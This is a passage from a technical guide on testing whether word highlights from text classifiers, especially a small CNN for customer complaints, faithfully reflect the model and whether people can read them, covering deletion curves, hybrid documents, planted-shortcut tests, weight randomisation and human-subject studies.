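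A rare surname would score just as high on surprise, so the program would also need a way to identify which words bear on urgency. With that, the tool can colour "not paid" as the phrase behind the prediction and underline "twice" as a word to check before accepting the prediction.

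## Testing whether the highlights reflect the model

A tool that highlights "not paid" as the phrase behind a prediction is right only if the network used that phrase, and attribution methods often disagree about what a network used. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of one BERT prediction about a film. One method gives the name "eastwood" the highest score, two give it the lowest and the fourth puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model relies on names could not tell from these explanations whether it does.

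Anyone can check by hand whether the highlights reflect the model if the network is as small as the one for complaints. Larger networks need tests, and developers can run several without involving users.

### Deletion curves

A deletion test ranks the words by score, blanks them one after another from the top, and runs the network after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the probability of the predicted class should fall faster than it does when words disappear in random order. The usual summary is the average drop over all N steps, or area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

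AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [P(text) − P(text without the top i words)]

For "refund was not paid", direct tracing gives the order "not", "paid", "was", "refund". With zero vectors as blanks, the probability of urgent changes as follows:

| Words blanked | Traced order | Average of all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

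The AOPC is 0.48 for the traced order and 0.27 for an average random one. No other order of these four words beats 0.48.

A pass shows that the top words matter more to the network than words picked at random. The test doesn't check the size of the scores, because it uses only their order. The influence matrix also puts "not" and "paid" first and passes, even though it made the evidence in this complaint look far too one-sided.

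Its "urgent" column gives both "refund" and "was" a score of zero, so the result is either 0.48 or 0.45, depending on which word the program blanks first. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) warns of such ties in image explanations, where 6% to 50% of the pixels scored exactly zero. Ties should also be common in text CNNs, because every word outside the winning n-grams scores zero.

Arras and colleagues ran the test on their newsgroup CNNs, using 4,963 posts of at least 100 words and blanking up to 50 words in each. In correctly classified posts, they blanked the strongest evidence for the true class. In misclassified posts, they blanked the strongest evidence against it, which should raise accuracy. LRP produced the steepest fall in accuracy on the first group and the steepest rise on the second. Squared gradients could not be used to identify counter-evidence because their lowest scores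 are mostly zeros, and blanking those words changed accuracy less than blanking random ones.

The results of Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, are harder to interpret. They tested a CNN with one layer of filters, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) and BERT. They masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the words and computed the area under the curve of the F1 score, so lower is better. These are the CNN's results, averaged over five training runs:

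| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 49 | 56 |
| Gradient, size only | 34 | 49 | 36 |
| Gradient times input, size only | 32 | 49 | 36 |
| Gradient times input, signed average | 47 | 62 | 64 |
| Occlusion | 54 | 60 | 61 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 52 | 60 | 65 |
| LIME | 56 | 59 | 66 |

On the movie reviews, which average 835 words, no method clearly beat a random order. On the other two datasets, rankings that ignore the sign of the scores did well, and most of those that keep it did badly. Signed rankings should have done better, because they leave the counter-evidence until last and so should lower the F1 score sooner. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over 300 dimensions smooths out the differences between words, but dividing each word's sum by 300 doesn't change the order of the words. The table is a weak basis for choosing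 a method, particularly because another test, which uses hybrid documents, favours signed scores on a similar CNN.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most tools mark a few words and leave the rest alone. Two measures test such a set of marks:

comprehensiveness = P(text) − P(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = P(text) − P(marked words alone)

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) explains that comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Suppose the tool marks only "not". Blanking it lowers the probability of urgent from 0.86 to 0.40, a comprehensiveness of 0.46. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.88, a sufficiency of −0.02. Sufficiency is negative because blanking the other words also removes "refund was", which is evidence against urgent. A word picked at random would average 0.13 for comprehensiveness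 and 0.36 for sufficiency, so "not" scores much better than a random word on both measures.

Marking "not paid" improves the scores to 0.55 and −0.09, but that doesn't make the phrase a better explanation, because blanking two words usually lowers the probability more than blanking one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore removes the same number of words for every method and includes a random selection of the same size for comparison. It also counts how often the class changes, whereas other studies measure how far the probability falls. Its sufficiency is the share of texts that keep their class, so a higher value is better. This direction varies between studies, so published figures can't be compared without checking it.

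The measures can contradict each other. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that do best on one faithfulness measure may have the worst sufficiency. Repeated evidence can cause a similar conflict. In "refund was not paid not paid", a mark on the first "not paid" has a comprehensiveness of zero, because the second copy keeps the score the same when the first is removed. Its sufficiency is −0.09, as good as before. The mark is faithful, since the network did use that phrase, but a team that looked only at comprehensiveness would reject it.

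Both measures also give a pale highlight the same weight as a dark one. *Noiser* (2025) uses softer versions, better suited to a display with graded shading, that randomly mask part of each word's vector in proportion to the word's score.

### Are blanked texts a fair test?

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, object that deleting words produces broken sentences, so a drop in probability may come partly from the damage rather than the loss of the word. For example, deleting "not" from "refund was not paid" leaves "refund was ___ paid", which no customer would write. Xiong and colleagues add that removing a word also changes what its neighbours contribute, so deleting "not" changes the contribution of "paid".

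*Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested ways to fill the gap with more natural content in image classifiers. The replacements that removed information most effectively also pushed images away from the training data fastest, and generated content did not resolve this trade-off. Text has a similar problem, since a language model used to fill the gap may put the original word back.

The result depends on what replaces the removed word, as it did for occlusion. Removing "not" and closing the gap lowers the probability to 0.29 instead of 0.40. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that deletion curves in general depend on the replacement. A test with zero vectors also favours occlusion with zero vectors, because occlusion measures exactly the first step of the curve.

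For a team that controls its own classifier, the best reply to this objection seems to be Hase and colleagues' remedy of training the network on texts with missing words. Even without that training, the objection is weaker for a one-layer CNN without biases than for BERT.

A poor deletion score does not prove that an explanation is wrong, and the deletion metric is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with another test. *Attribution Through the Decoder* argues that only independent ground truth could show that the metric has failed. Hybrid documents and planted shortcuts are attempts to provide such ground truth.

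### Removing features inside the network

Xiong and colleagues avoided broken sentences by leaving the words in place and switching off features inside the network. Besides reviews and complaints, they used 961 due-diligence reports, averaging 2,635 words, in which a financial institution had graded customers as low or high risk. As with the complaints, they zeroed the 150 highest-scoring dimensions of the word vectors, which left this accuracy:

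| Texts | Random dimensions | Signed gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk reports | 100% | 95.2% | 6.0% |
| High-risk reports | 98.8% | 100% | 89% |
| Positive Yelp reviews | 92.7% | 96.4% | 2.1% |
| Negative Yelp reviews | 92.4% | 98.1% | 95.7% |

Deletions guided by LRP sharply reduced accuracy on one class in each dataset and barely changed it on the other. This is probably because a two-class network must still return one of the classes after losing most of its input. If it defaults to "high risk", accuracy on the high-risk reports cannot drop much, however good the explanation was. Deleting words can have the same effect, so every deletion test should report accuracy separately for each class and record what the network returns for a blank text.

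They also switched off whole filters. Of the 415 complaints about bank accounts, the model still classified 7 correctly without the 15 filters that LRP scored highest, and 71 without the 15 that signed gradients scored highest. When they ranked filters by the difference between their LRP scores for bank accounts and credit cards, switching off the top filters moved 367 complaints to the credit-card class, compared with 42 when they ranked by the bank-account score alone. This supports explanations that contrast two classes, but it does not favour LRP, because the same test with signed gradients moved 389.

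Neither test checks the word highlights a clerk sees. A dimension of the word vectors spans every word in the text, and a filter's total doesn't show how a method divided it between "not" and "paid".

### Comparing one network with another

A team with two candidate classifiers may want the one with the more faithful highlights. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why ordinary deletion scores cannot tell them. They take two linear models with four features, all present:

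f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Each feature's weight is its exact contribution, so both explanations are perfect. Removing the features of f₁ one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the average is 0.90, because one feature has most of the weight. The gap can be larger in real networks. On one dataset, the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

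Their correction places each score between the lowest and highest that any order of the words could reach:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trying every order takes too long for texts of more than about a dozen words, so the search then keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. With the complaint's limits of 0.04 and 0.48, the traced order has a normalised score of 1 and an average random order has 0.54, so normalised scores still need a random baseline.

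Edin and colleagues tested transformers, not CNNs, and found that normalisation can change which model looks more faithful. They list eleven earlier studies that compared raw scores across models, including Hase and colleagues'. The objection to comparing raw scores also applies to Atanasova and colleagues' finding that the CNN had the best faithfulness scores for seven of nine methods. It applies again where *B-cos LM* (2025) compares the comprehensiveness scores of ordinary BERT and a version redesigned to be easier to explain.

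Arras and colleagues had recognised in 2017 that deletion curves could not compare their CNN with a support vector machine. They proposed a different measure, which condenses each text into one vector, the sum of its word vectors weighted by their attributions:

d = Σₜ Rₜ xₜ

Here Rₜ is the word's score and xₜ is its vector. A simple classifier then assigns each text the majority class among the texts with the most similar vectors. If the attributions pick out the words that indicate the topic, this classifier should have high accuracy.

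For the two-word CNN, LRP weights gave 78.5% and squared gradients 77.7%. Weighting each dimension of a word separately raised these to 80.8% and 79.9%. Weights based on word rarity reached 68.2%, and equal weights 62.1%. The support vector machine's best result was 79.8%, in its own vector space.

These figures are less informative than they look because Arras and colleagues computed the attributions for the class the network had predicted, so the vectors can encode that prediction. If the measure mostly recovers the CNN's predictions, any reasonable attribution method would score close to the CNN's own accuracy of 80.2%.

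Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test on the due-diligence reports, where LRP weights raised one classifier from 54.1% to 100%. They describe the weights as favouring words relevant to the actual class. If they computed the LRP scores for the true label, the vectors already contained information about that label.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues get round broken sentences by mixing texts whose classes they know. They split the test texts into sentences, shuffle these, join them ten at a time and let the network classify the result. Then they find the word with the highest score for the predicted class. The method gets a hit if that word came from a text of the predicted class:

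pointing accuracy = hits / hybrid texts

They discard hybrids whose predicted class matches none of the sources.

Joining an urgent and a routine complaint gives "refund was not paid refund was paid". Filter A outputs 3.0 for "not paid" and filter B outputs 2.0 for "was paid", so the network predicts "urgent" with a probability of 0.73. Direct tracing gives "not" the highest score, which counts as a hit because the word comes from the urgent complaint. Squared gradients of the logit difference give the same score to four words, two from each complaint, so breaking the tie at random gives a 50% chance of a hit.

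The experiment used a CNN with 150 filters, each five words wide, and one linear layer. The tests used about 7,550 hybrids of Yelp reviews and 3,000 hybrids of newsgroup posts.

| Method | Yelp, 2 classes | Newsgroups, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Gradient size, class logit | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input, class logit | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input, probability | 0.95 | 0.81 |
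| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| LRP | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Signed scores did clearly better than gradient size on Yelp, where gradient size was barely better than chance. The gap between 0.86 and 0.95 also supports the earlier advice to explain the difference between the logits, which ranks words in the same order as the probability does.

Occlusion did worse than a random word on Yelp, where ten sentences of opinion are likely to repeat the same evidence.

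Passing this test shows that a method can find the part of a text that drove the prediction. However, the cause is known only approximately, because a positive review may contain a negative sentence. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures. The test counts only the top-ranked word, so a method can score well and still highlight irrelevant words ranked lower. *B-cos LM* applies the idea to BERT, using synthetic texts built from segments of different classes.

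### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues make the cause certain by planting it. A team with a complaint classifier could follow their protocol like this:

1. Invent two words that occur nowhere in the data, one for urgent and one for routine.
2. Copy a sample of complaints, insert one of the two words at a random place in each, and set the label to match. Add the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger.
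3. Train a second network of the same design on the enlarged data.
4. Test both networks on new complaints that all contain a planted word. The second network should be right almost every time and the original no more often than chance.
5. Explain the second network's predictions and check whether the planted words come out on top.

The measure for the last step is

precision@k = (planted words among the k highest-scoring words) / k

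averaged over the texts, where k is the number of planted words in each. A second measure is how far down the ranking one must go to find them all. Step 4 matters because a network that never learned the shortcut makes the test void. In the experiments, the networks with shortcuts were at least 99.7% accurate on the planted texts and the originals got 50%.

In tests with BERT and an LSTM, some popular configurations of attribution methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts. A method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. Seemingly minor choices, such as whether to explain the logit or the probability, could make a large difference.

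The experiments did not include a CNN, and one of the shortcuts would not work for one. In that shortcut, the order of two planted words determines the class, and the words may be up to 50 words apart. A CNN with three-word filters cannot learn this unless the two words are next to each other, because max-pooling discards their positions.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because an invented word that determines the class by itself is about the easiest cause to find, while real predictions often combine several weak causes. The test also uses a retrained copy of the network, not the one that clerks will use.

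### Randomising the weights

If a network with random weights produces the same highlights as the trained one, the highlights do not reflect what the network learned. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, explains the same texts again and compares the two rankings, for example with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₜ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dₜ is the difference between a word's two ranks, and n is the number of words. The formula assumes there are no ties. Over many texts, ρ should average close to zero.

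A related check is to swap the class weights, so that filter A counts toward routine and filter B toward urgent. Every traced score in the complaint should then change sign, and does. But the squared gradients of the logit difference stay at 1 for all four words, so a clerk would see the same highlights from a network that had learned the opposite.

Atanasova and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing how well explanations from trained and untrained networks matched words that people had marked. For the CNN on sentence pairs, the match for gradient size was 0.60 with training and 0.34 without it, while random scores got 0.30. Training did not improve the match for guided backpropagation, which lets only non-negative gradients pass through ReLU. It got 0.27 with training and 0.30 without it when they averaged its scores over each word's vector. Directly comparing the word scores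 from trained and untrained networks would be a cleaner test because it needs no human marks.

Passing a weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that the highlights reflect a CNN. Random filters select different n-grams, so the scores change under almost any attribution method, including plain gradients, which ignore the word's own vector. Randomising only the class weights is a stricter test because the filters still select the same n-grams.

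### A minimum set of tests before release

Before releasing a tool, a team should test the displayed highlights, after any thresholding or merging into n-grams, as well as the underlying scores. A few hundred held-out texts per class should be enough for a first check. They should include misclassified texts, where a misleading highlight does the most harm.

1. **Removal.** Compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the marked words, separately for each class. Compare them with at least ten random selections of the same number of words. Repeat the test with a second way of removing words, and record both.
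2. **Hybrid texts.** Join sentences from complaints of different classes and check that the strongest mark comes from the right source far more often than a random word does.
3. **Planted words.** Train a copy of the network with one invented word per class and one adjacent pair. The single words should come out on top almost every time.
4. **Random weights.** Randomise the class weights, then the whole network, and confirm that the marks change.

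These tests take little computation for a small CNN. There is no agreed threshold for passing, but highlights that do no better than random words in either of the first two tests are not ready for users. If only one class fails, the team can first check whether the network predicts that class for a blank text, which would explain a poor removal score. If it doesn't, the tool should show that class's predictions without highlights until the team finds the cause.

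## Testing whether people can read the explanation

A complaint tool may mark the words "not paid" and pass every removal test, but the clerk may still not know how to interpret the mark. Researchers have tested how people read explanations using three kinds of task that don't involve making a real decision.

| Task | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the highlights, or compare them with the words one expected | The highlights look like reasons | Whether the model used those words |
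| Guess the model's output | People can tell which class the highlights count for | Whether people would notice that the output is wrong |
| Choose the better of two models | People can spot odd behaviour in a model | Whether people can judge a single prediction |

### Rating the highlights

The simplest check is whether the highlights match the words a person would have marked. Winkler and Vogelsang did this for their influence matrices, sorting every test text into one of four groups. A perfect match highlighted exactly the expected words, and a partial match highlighted only some of them. A mixed match added irrelevant words, and a mismatch contained none of the expected ones. Matches were perfect for 59% of 546 questions, compared with the 57% of specification sentences and 32% of film reviews mentioned earlier.

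For the specifications and the questions, matches were much worse when the network chose the wrong class. Winkler and Vogelsang treat this as a natural failure of their method, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's objection to such comparisons applies here. A network that chooses the wrong class has probably relied on other words, and a faithful highlight should show those.

Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, instead asked clinicians to rate the output of two kinds of model. They trained a CNN for each of ten conditions, such as alcohol abuse and advanced heart disease, on 1,610 hospital discharge summaries. To find the phrases that mattered, they computed gradients with respect to the filters' scores for each phrase, not the word vectors, and took the five phrases with the largest gradients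 for each condition across all the summaries. They compared these with the five most important medical concepts in a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. The forest's input came from cTAKES, a program that extracts medical terms from notes.

Clinicians rated each phrase or concept from 0 (unrelated to the condition) to 3 (a direct indicator). They saw only the name of the condition and did not know where the phrases came from. In 300 ratings, the CNN's phrases averaged 2.44 and the cTAKES concepts 1.9.

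Wording may explain part of that gap. cTAKES returns general labels such as "Heart", while the CNN's phrases come directly from the notes, such as "EF 20 30", a measurement of how well the heart pumps. The clinicians had also labelled the notes, so they knew the definitions the networks had learned. And they rated phrases that mattered across the whole collection, which is what a developer looks at. The study therefore doesn't show how well a doctor would understand the highlights for one patient.

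The clinicians' comments are still useful for deciding how to display the explanation. The clinicians found "depression" easier to interpret when the phrase included neighbouring diagnoses than when the word stood alone.

An average rating also hides the phrases a developer most needs to see. The CNN's list for alcohol abuse included "Drug Reactions Attending", which looks like part of the headings on a hospital form. A clinician would presumably rate it low, but it may show that the network learned something about the form instead of the patient.

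### Good ratings for highlights that ignore the model

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also calls plausibility "persuasiveness", and defines it without regard to whether the explanation reflects the model. A program could underline "not paid" wherever the phrase occurs, without running the network. Clerks would give it full marks for "refund was not paid", even if the network had relied on the customer's name.

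In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) tested explanations for medical billing codes, including those from a convolutional text classifier. They showed a physician four snippets for each of 100 predicted codes. Each snippet contained the four-word phrase a method had ranked highest, with five words of context on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

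| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| CNN with attention | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN with max-pooling | 36 | 13 |

The snippets in the top row came from a search for words that resemble the code's description. The search didn't use a classifier, so its snippets could be faithful to one only by luck. Yet it did about as well as the CNN with attention, which learns for each code how much weight to give every position in the text. Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the search an advantage by leaving out the roughly 12% of cases where it found nothing. With a single physician, the difference between 48 and 46 means little, but the result is enough to show that such ratings aren't evidence of faithfulness.

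The max-pooling CNN's low score may be partly due to how its snippets were chosen. The researchers added up the class weights of the filters that selected a phrase and ignored how strongly those filters responded. In the complaint, "not paid" and "refund was" would each count 1 for their class, although they contributed 3.0 and 1.2 to the logits.

Developers can also train a network to produce highlights that people like. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares two CNNs that give each sentence of a film review a weight. One learned the weights from sentences that people had marked as reasons, and the other learned them without those marks. Crowdworkers saw two copies of each review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the review's class. Over 166 reviews that both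 networks had classified correctly, they preferred the highlights from the network trained on human reasons in 43% of cases, preferred the other network's in 20%, and rated the two equal in the rest.

In the reviews that both networks got wrong, the preferred network tended to highlight sentences that supported its mistake, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct class. Strout and colleagues consider the sample too small to be conclusive, and their reported accuracies imply that it was nine reviews. The result is still a warning for decision support, because the highlights people preferred might have made these errors harder to catch.

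Work on faithfulness does not automatically improve ratings either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* studies step-by-step explanations by language models and concludes that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together.

### Guessing the model's output

In a forward prediction test, people see a text with highlights and guess what the model predicted, even if they think the prediction is wrong. The test connects the highlights to the model more closely than a rating does, because answers are scored against the model's output.

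*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) examined how people's guesses of a model's predictions relate to deletion scores. The study used a logistic regression and a feed-forward network with 512 hidden units, but no CNN, and people guessed only the feed-forward network's predictions. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as coming from a group on Christianity or one on atheism. Five crowdworkers saw each text with its 10 or 20 top words highlighted. Nguyen included many misclassified texts, which made up 38% of the film reviews.

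| Highlights | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85% | 76% |
| Removing one word at a time | 87% | 74% |
| Signed gradients | 85% | 79% |

All the methods clearly beat random words. But a text's deletion score (AOPC) only weakly predicted whether people would guess correctly. For the film reviews, the correlation was about 0.15 when the network was right and 0.29 to 0.37 when it was wrong. Nguyen attributes the difference to the workers' own reading of the review, which helped them only when the network agreed with that reading. For the newsgroup posts, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.34.

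In another test, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words in the film reviews with random ones. With eight replaced, the AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04. The share of correct guesses fell only from 86% to 65%, so people can do fairly well with highlights that are mostly random.

People can also guess the network's prediction wrongly when the highlights are probably faithful. The network had learned to associate the names "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. When it misclassified a negative review as positive, those names were among the highlights, but most workers guessed "negative". In a post from the atheism group, the highlights included "thank", "question" and "seminary", all more common in the Christianity group. The network predicted Christianity, but workers guessed atheism. Nguyen suggests also showing counter-evidence, such as the word "atheists", or how often each word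 occurs in each class.

### What people believe before they see the highlights

People who ignore the highlights can still guess an accurate model's output by classifying the text themselves. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that this distorts many tests with human participants. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs.

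One objection is that Nguyen's workers may have relied only on their own beliefs, but Nguyen's figures contradict this. For positive reviews that the network had called negative, workers guessed the network's answer 36% of the time with ten random words highlighted, and 78% of the time with words chosen by removal. Workers who ignored the highlights would have done equally badly with both. The objection is more serious for tests that contain few wrong predictions, such as the one in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025). Participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without help, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. The models were right on 80% to 90% of the texts, so anyone who classified every text correctly would score that much without looking at the explanation.

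González and colleagues tested their argument with BERT models that find answers in Wikipedia passages. They trained one model normally and another to return the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs, a rule no person would expect. Separate groups of crowdworkers, 123 people in total, guessed the models' answers.

| Highlights | Correct guesses, normal model | Correct guesses, odd model |
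|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Both methods helped, but their ranking reversed between the normal model and the odd model. Integrated gradients may still be more faithful, since the participants were not experts and many found its highlights irrelevant in a related test. The experiment shows that a team could choose a different method depending on which model it used for the test.

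How participants use the explanations also matters. Participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) studied explanations and then made predictions for new cases without them, so the highlights could not reveal the answer. The study compared five methods on text and tabular data. Predictions clearly improved only with LIME on tabular data, and with a method based on typical examples when people had to predict the effect of changing an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

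González and colleagues object that people can't learn a model's behaviour from so few examples. Hiding the highlights is a reasonable way to test whether a developer has understood the model in general, but it is too strict a test for a clerk, who sees the highlights with every complaint.

### Three tasks on the same network

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran the most relevant human tests for this kind of classifier, because they applied nine explanation methods to a CNN. The methods were LIME, Grad-CAM-Text, decision trees, word and n-gram versions of both LRP and DeepLIFT, and random selections of words and of n-grams. They recruited 367 crowdworkers for the tests on Amazon reviews. The tests on abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics used 121 students and graduates in those subjects or in engineering.

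Each task used 100 texts from each dataset, and the network had misclassified half of them. Participants saw up to three pieces of evidence. A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5. In the first two tasks below, participants could express no preference, which scored 0.

One task tested whether people could spot the weaker of two networks from their highlights. Participants saw each network's highlights on a text that both had put in the same class, and chose the more reasonable network. For the reviews, the weaker network had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the stronger network. For the abstracts, the weaker network had trained on a few narrow subfields and scored 0.85, compared with 0.94.

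On the reviews, all nine methods scored between −0.07 and 0.07, and none clearly beat a random selection. Participants barely agreed with one another either. On the abstracts, LRP with n-grams scored highest, at 0.12. It scored 0.24 when both networks were right and −0.01 when both were wrong.

Some participants judged how the highlights looked. When two explanations were about equally sensible, they preferred the one with more highlights. This counted against the decision trees, because the better network's tree usually needed fewer n-grams. Some participants also gave lower ratings to highlights that broke up a sentence strangely.

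The difficulty depends on how bad the weaker model is. In a similar test by González and colleagues, people who saw integrated gradients explanations picked the normal BERT model over the odd one 95% of the time. When the alternative was an ordinary model about 20 points worse on F1, they picked the better model only 52% of the time, no better than chance. With plain gradients, people picked the better model 89% of the time in the first comparison and 85% in the second. The networks in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test were only nine points apart.

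Participants saw the pieces of evidence without the text and guessed the text's class. The network had predicted each text's class with a probability above 0.9. A guess counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

**Judging uncertain cases.** This task used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and up to three pieces each of evidence and counter-evidence. They had to guess the true class, again without seeing the text.

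| Method | Predicted class, reviews | Predicted class, abstracts | Uncertain cases, reviews | Uncertain cases, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
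| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

LIME was the best method for showing people which class the network had predicted. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that this is because it selects words whose removal lowers the probability of that class. For the abstracts, random n-grams scored slightly higher than the single words chosen by LRP, so a few words of context can help more than a better-chosen single word.

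LIME lost its advantage in the uncertain cases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this happened because LIME showed people good evidence for both sides, as single words without context, which left them undecided. LRP with n-grams did comparatively well on both datasets.

But every method scored below zero on the uncertain texts that the network had misclassified. Even when shown random words, participants scored 0.53 on the reviews that the network had classified correctly and −0.43 on those it had misclassified, probably because they mostly followed the class shown on the screen.

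On the abstracts, LRP with n-grams scored 0.60 when the network was right, about twice the score of either random selection. When the network was wrong, LRP scored −0.26, about the same as random n-grams (−0.25). Its overall advantage on the abstracts came from people following correct predictions more confidently, and it did not help them catch the wrong ones.

### Convincing evidence for wrong predictions

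The scores for guessing the predicted class look different once they are split by whether the network was right.

| Method | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Abstracts, network right | Abstracts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| LRP, n-grams | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
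| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

LIME's evidence was nearly as convincing for wrong predictions as for right ones. This helps developers, who can use clear evidence for a mistake to see what the network has learned wrongly and what kind of training text might correct it. But a clerk who treats convincing evidence as a sign of good advice risks accepting bad advice.

On the reviews, LRP and DeepLIFT with n-grams gave people convincing evidence mainly when the network was right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use this to explain why LRP did well in uncertain cases. For one abstract, the network predicted physics and gave the true class, computer science, a probability of only 0.07. LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", but a participant recognised the phrase as computer science and confidently chose the right class. Their explanation is less persuasive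 for the abstracts as a whole, where LRP's evidence was almost as convincing for wrong predictions as for right ones. That result comes from confident predictions, though, and the evidence may differ in uncertain cases.

A team shouldn't choose a method just because the evidence it shows for wrong predictions looks weak. If "not paid" misled the network in "refund was not paid twice", a faithful method has to mark "not paid", even if it looks convincing. Participants in this study couldn't see the text when they judged uncertain cases, so a clerk who sees the whole complaint might catch more errors than they did.

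### Designing a reading test

Human tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers now have a language model make the guesses. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers to questions about a text. Marking single words or short spans improved the guesses almost not at all or made them worse, while showing the most influential sentence helped, which fits the human results on context. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can guess without using the explanation, much as a person can rely on prior beliefs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects guesses from both people and language models before and after the explanation appears, which makes it possible to measure how much the explanation adds. A language model is useful for trying out the questions,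 but its guesses can't show that clerks will understand the highlights.

The people in the test should resemble the eventual users. *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022) found that its medical coding system still required professional coders to use it, even though the system predicted codes more accurately than the coders did. Crowdworkers can judge whether a film review is positive, but they are poor substitutes for specialists when the text is specialised.

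For the complaint tool, a team could ask clerks to guess the network's prediction from the full complaint, with highlights exactly as the tool will display them. Different groups of clerks could see the network's highlights, no highlights, random marks, or marks on phrases from a fixed list, such as "not paid". About half of the complaints should be ones the network misclassified, and the team should report results for these separately. If clerks guess no better with the network's highlights than with the fixed list, they may be recognising familiar phrases without learning anything about the network.

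To detect a rise from 70% to 80% correct with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the test needs about 300 independent guesses from each group. If each clerk judges many complaints, the guesses are not independent and the team needs more of them.

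## Using explanations to find and repair a faulty classifier

Developers can judge an explanation by whether it helps them repair the classifier. If the repaired classifier makes fewer errors on new texts, the explanation was useful, even if a clerk could not understand it.

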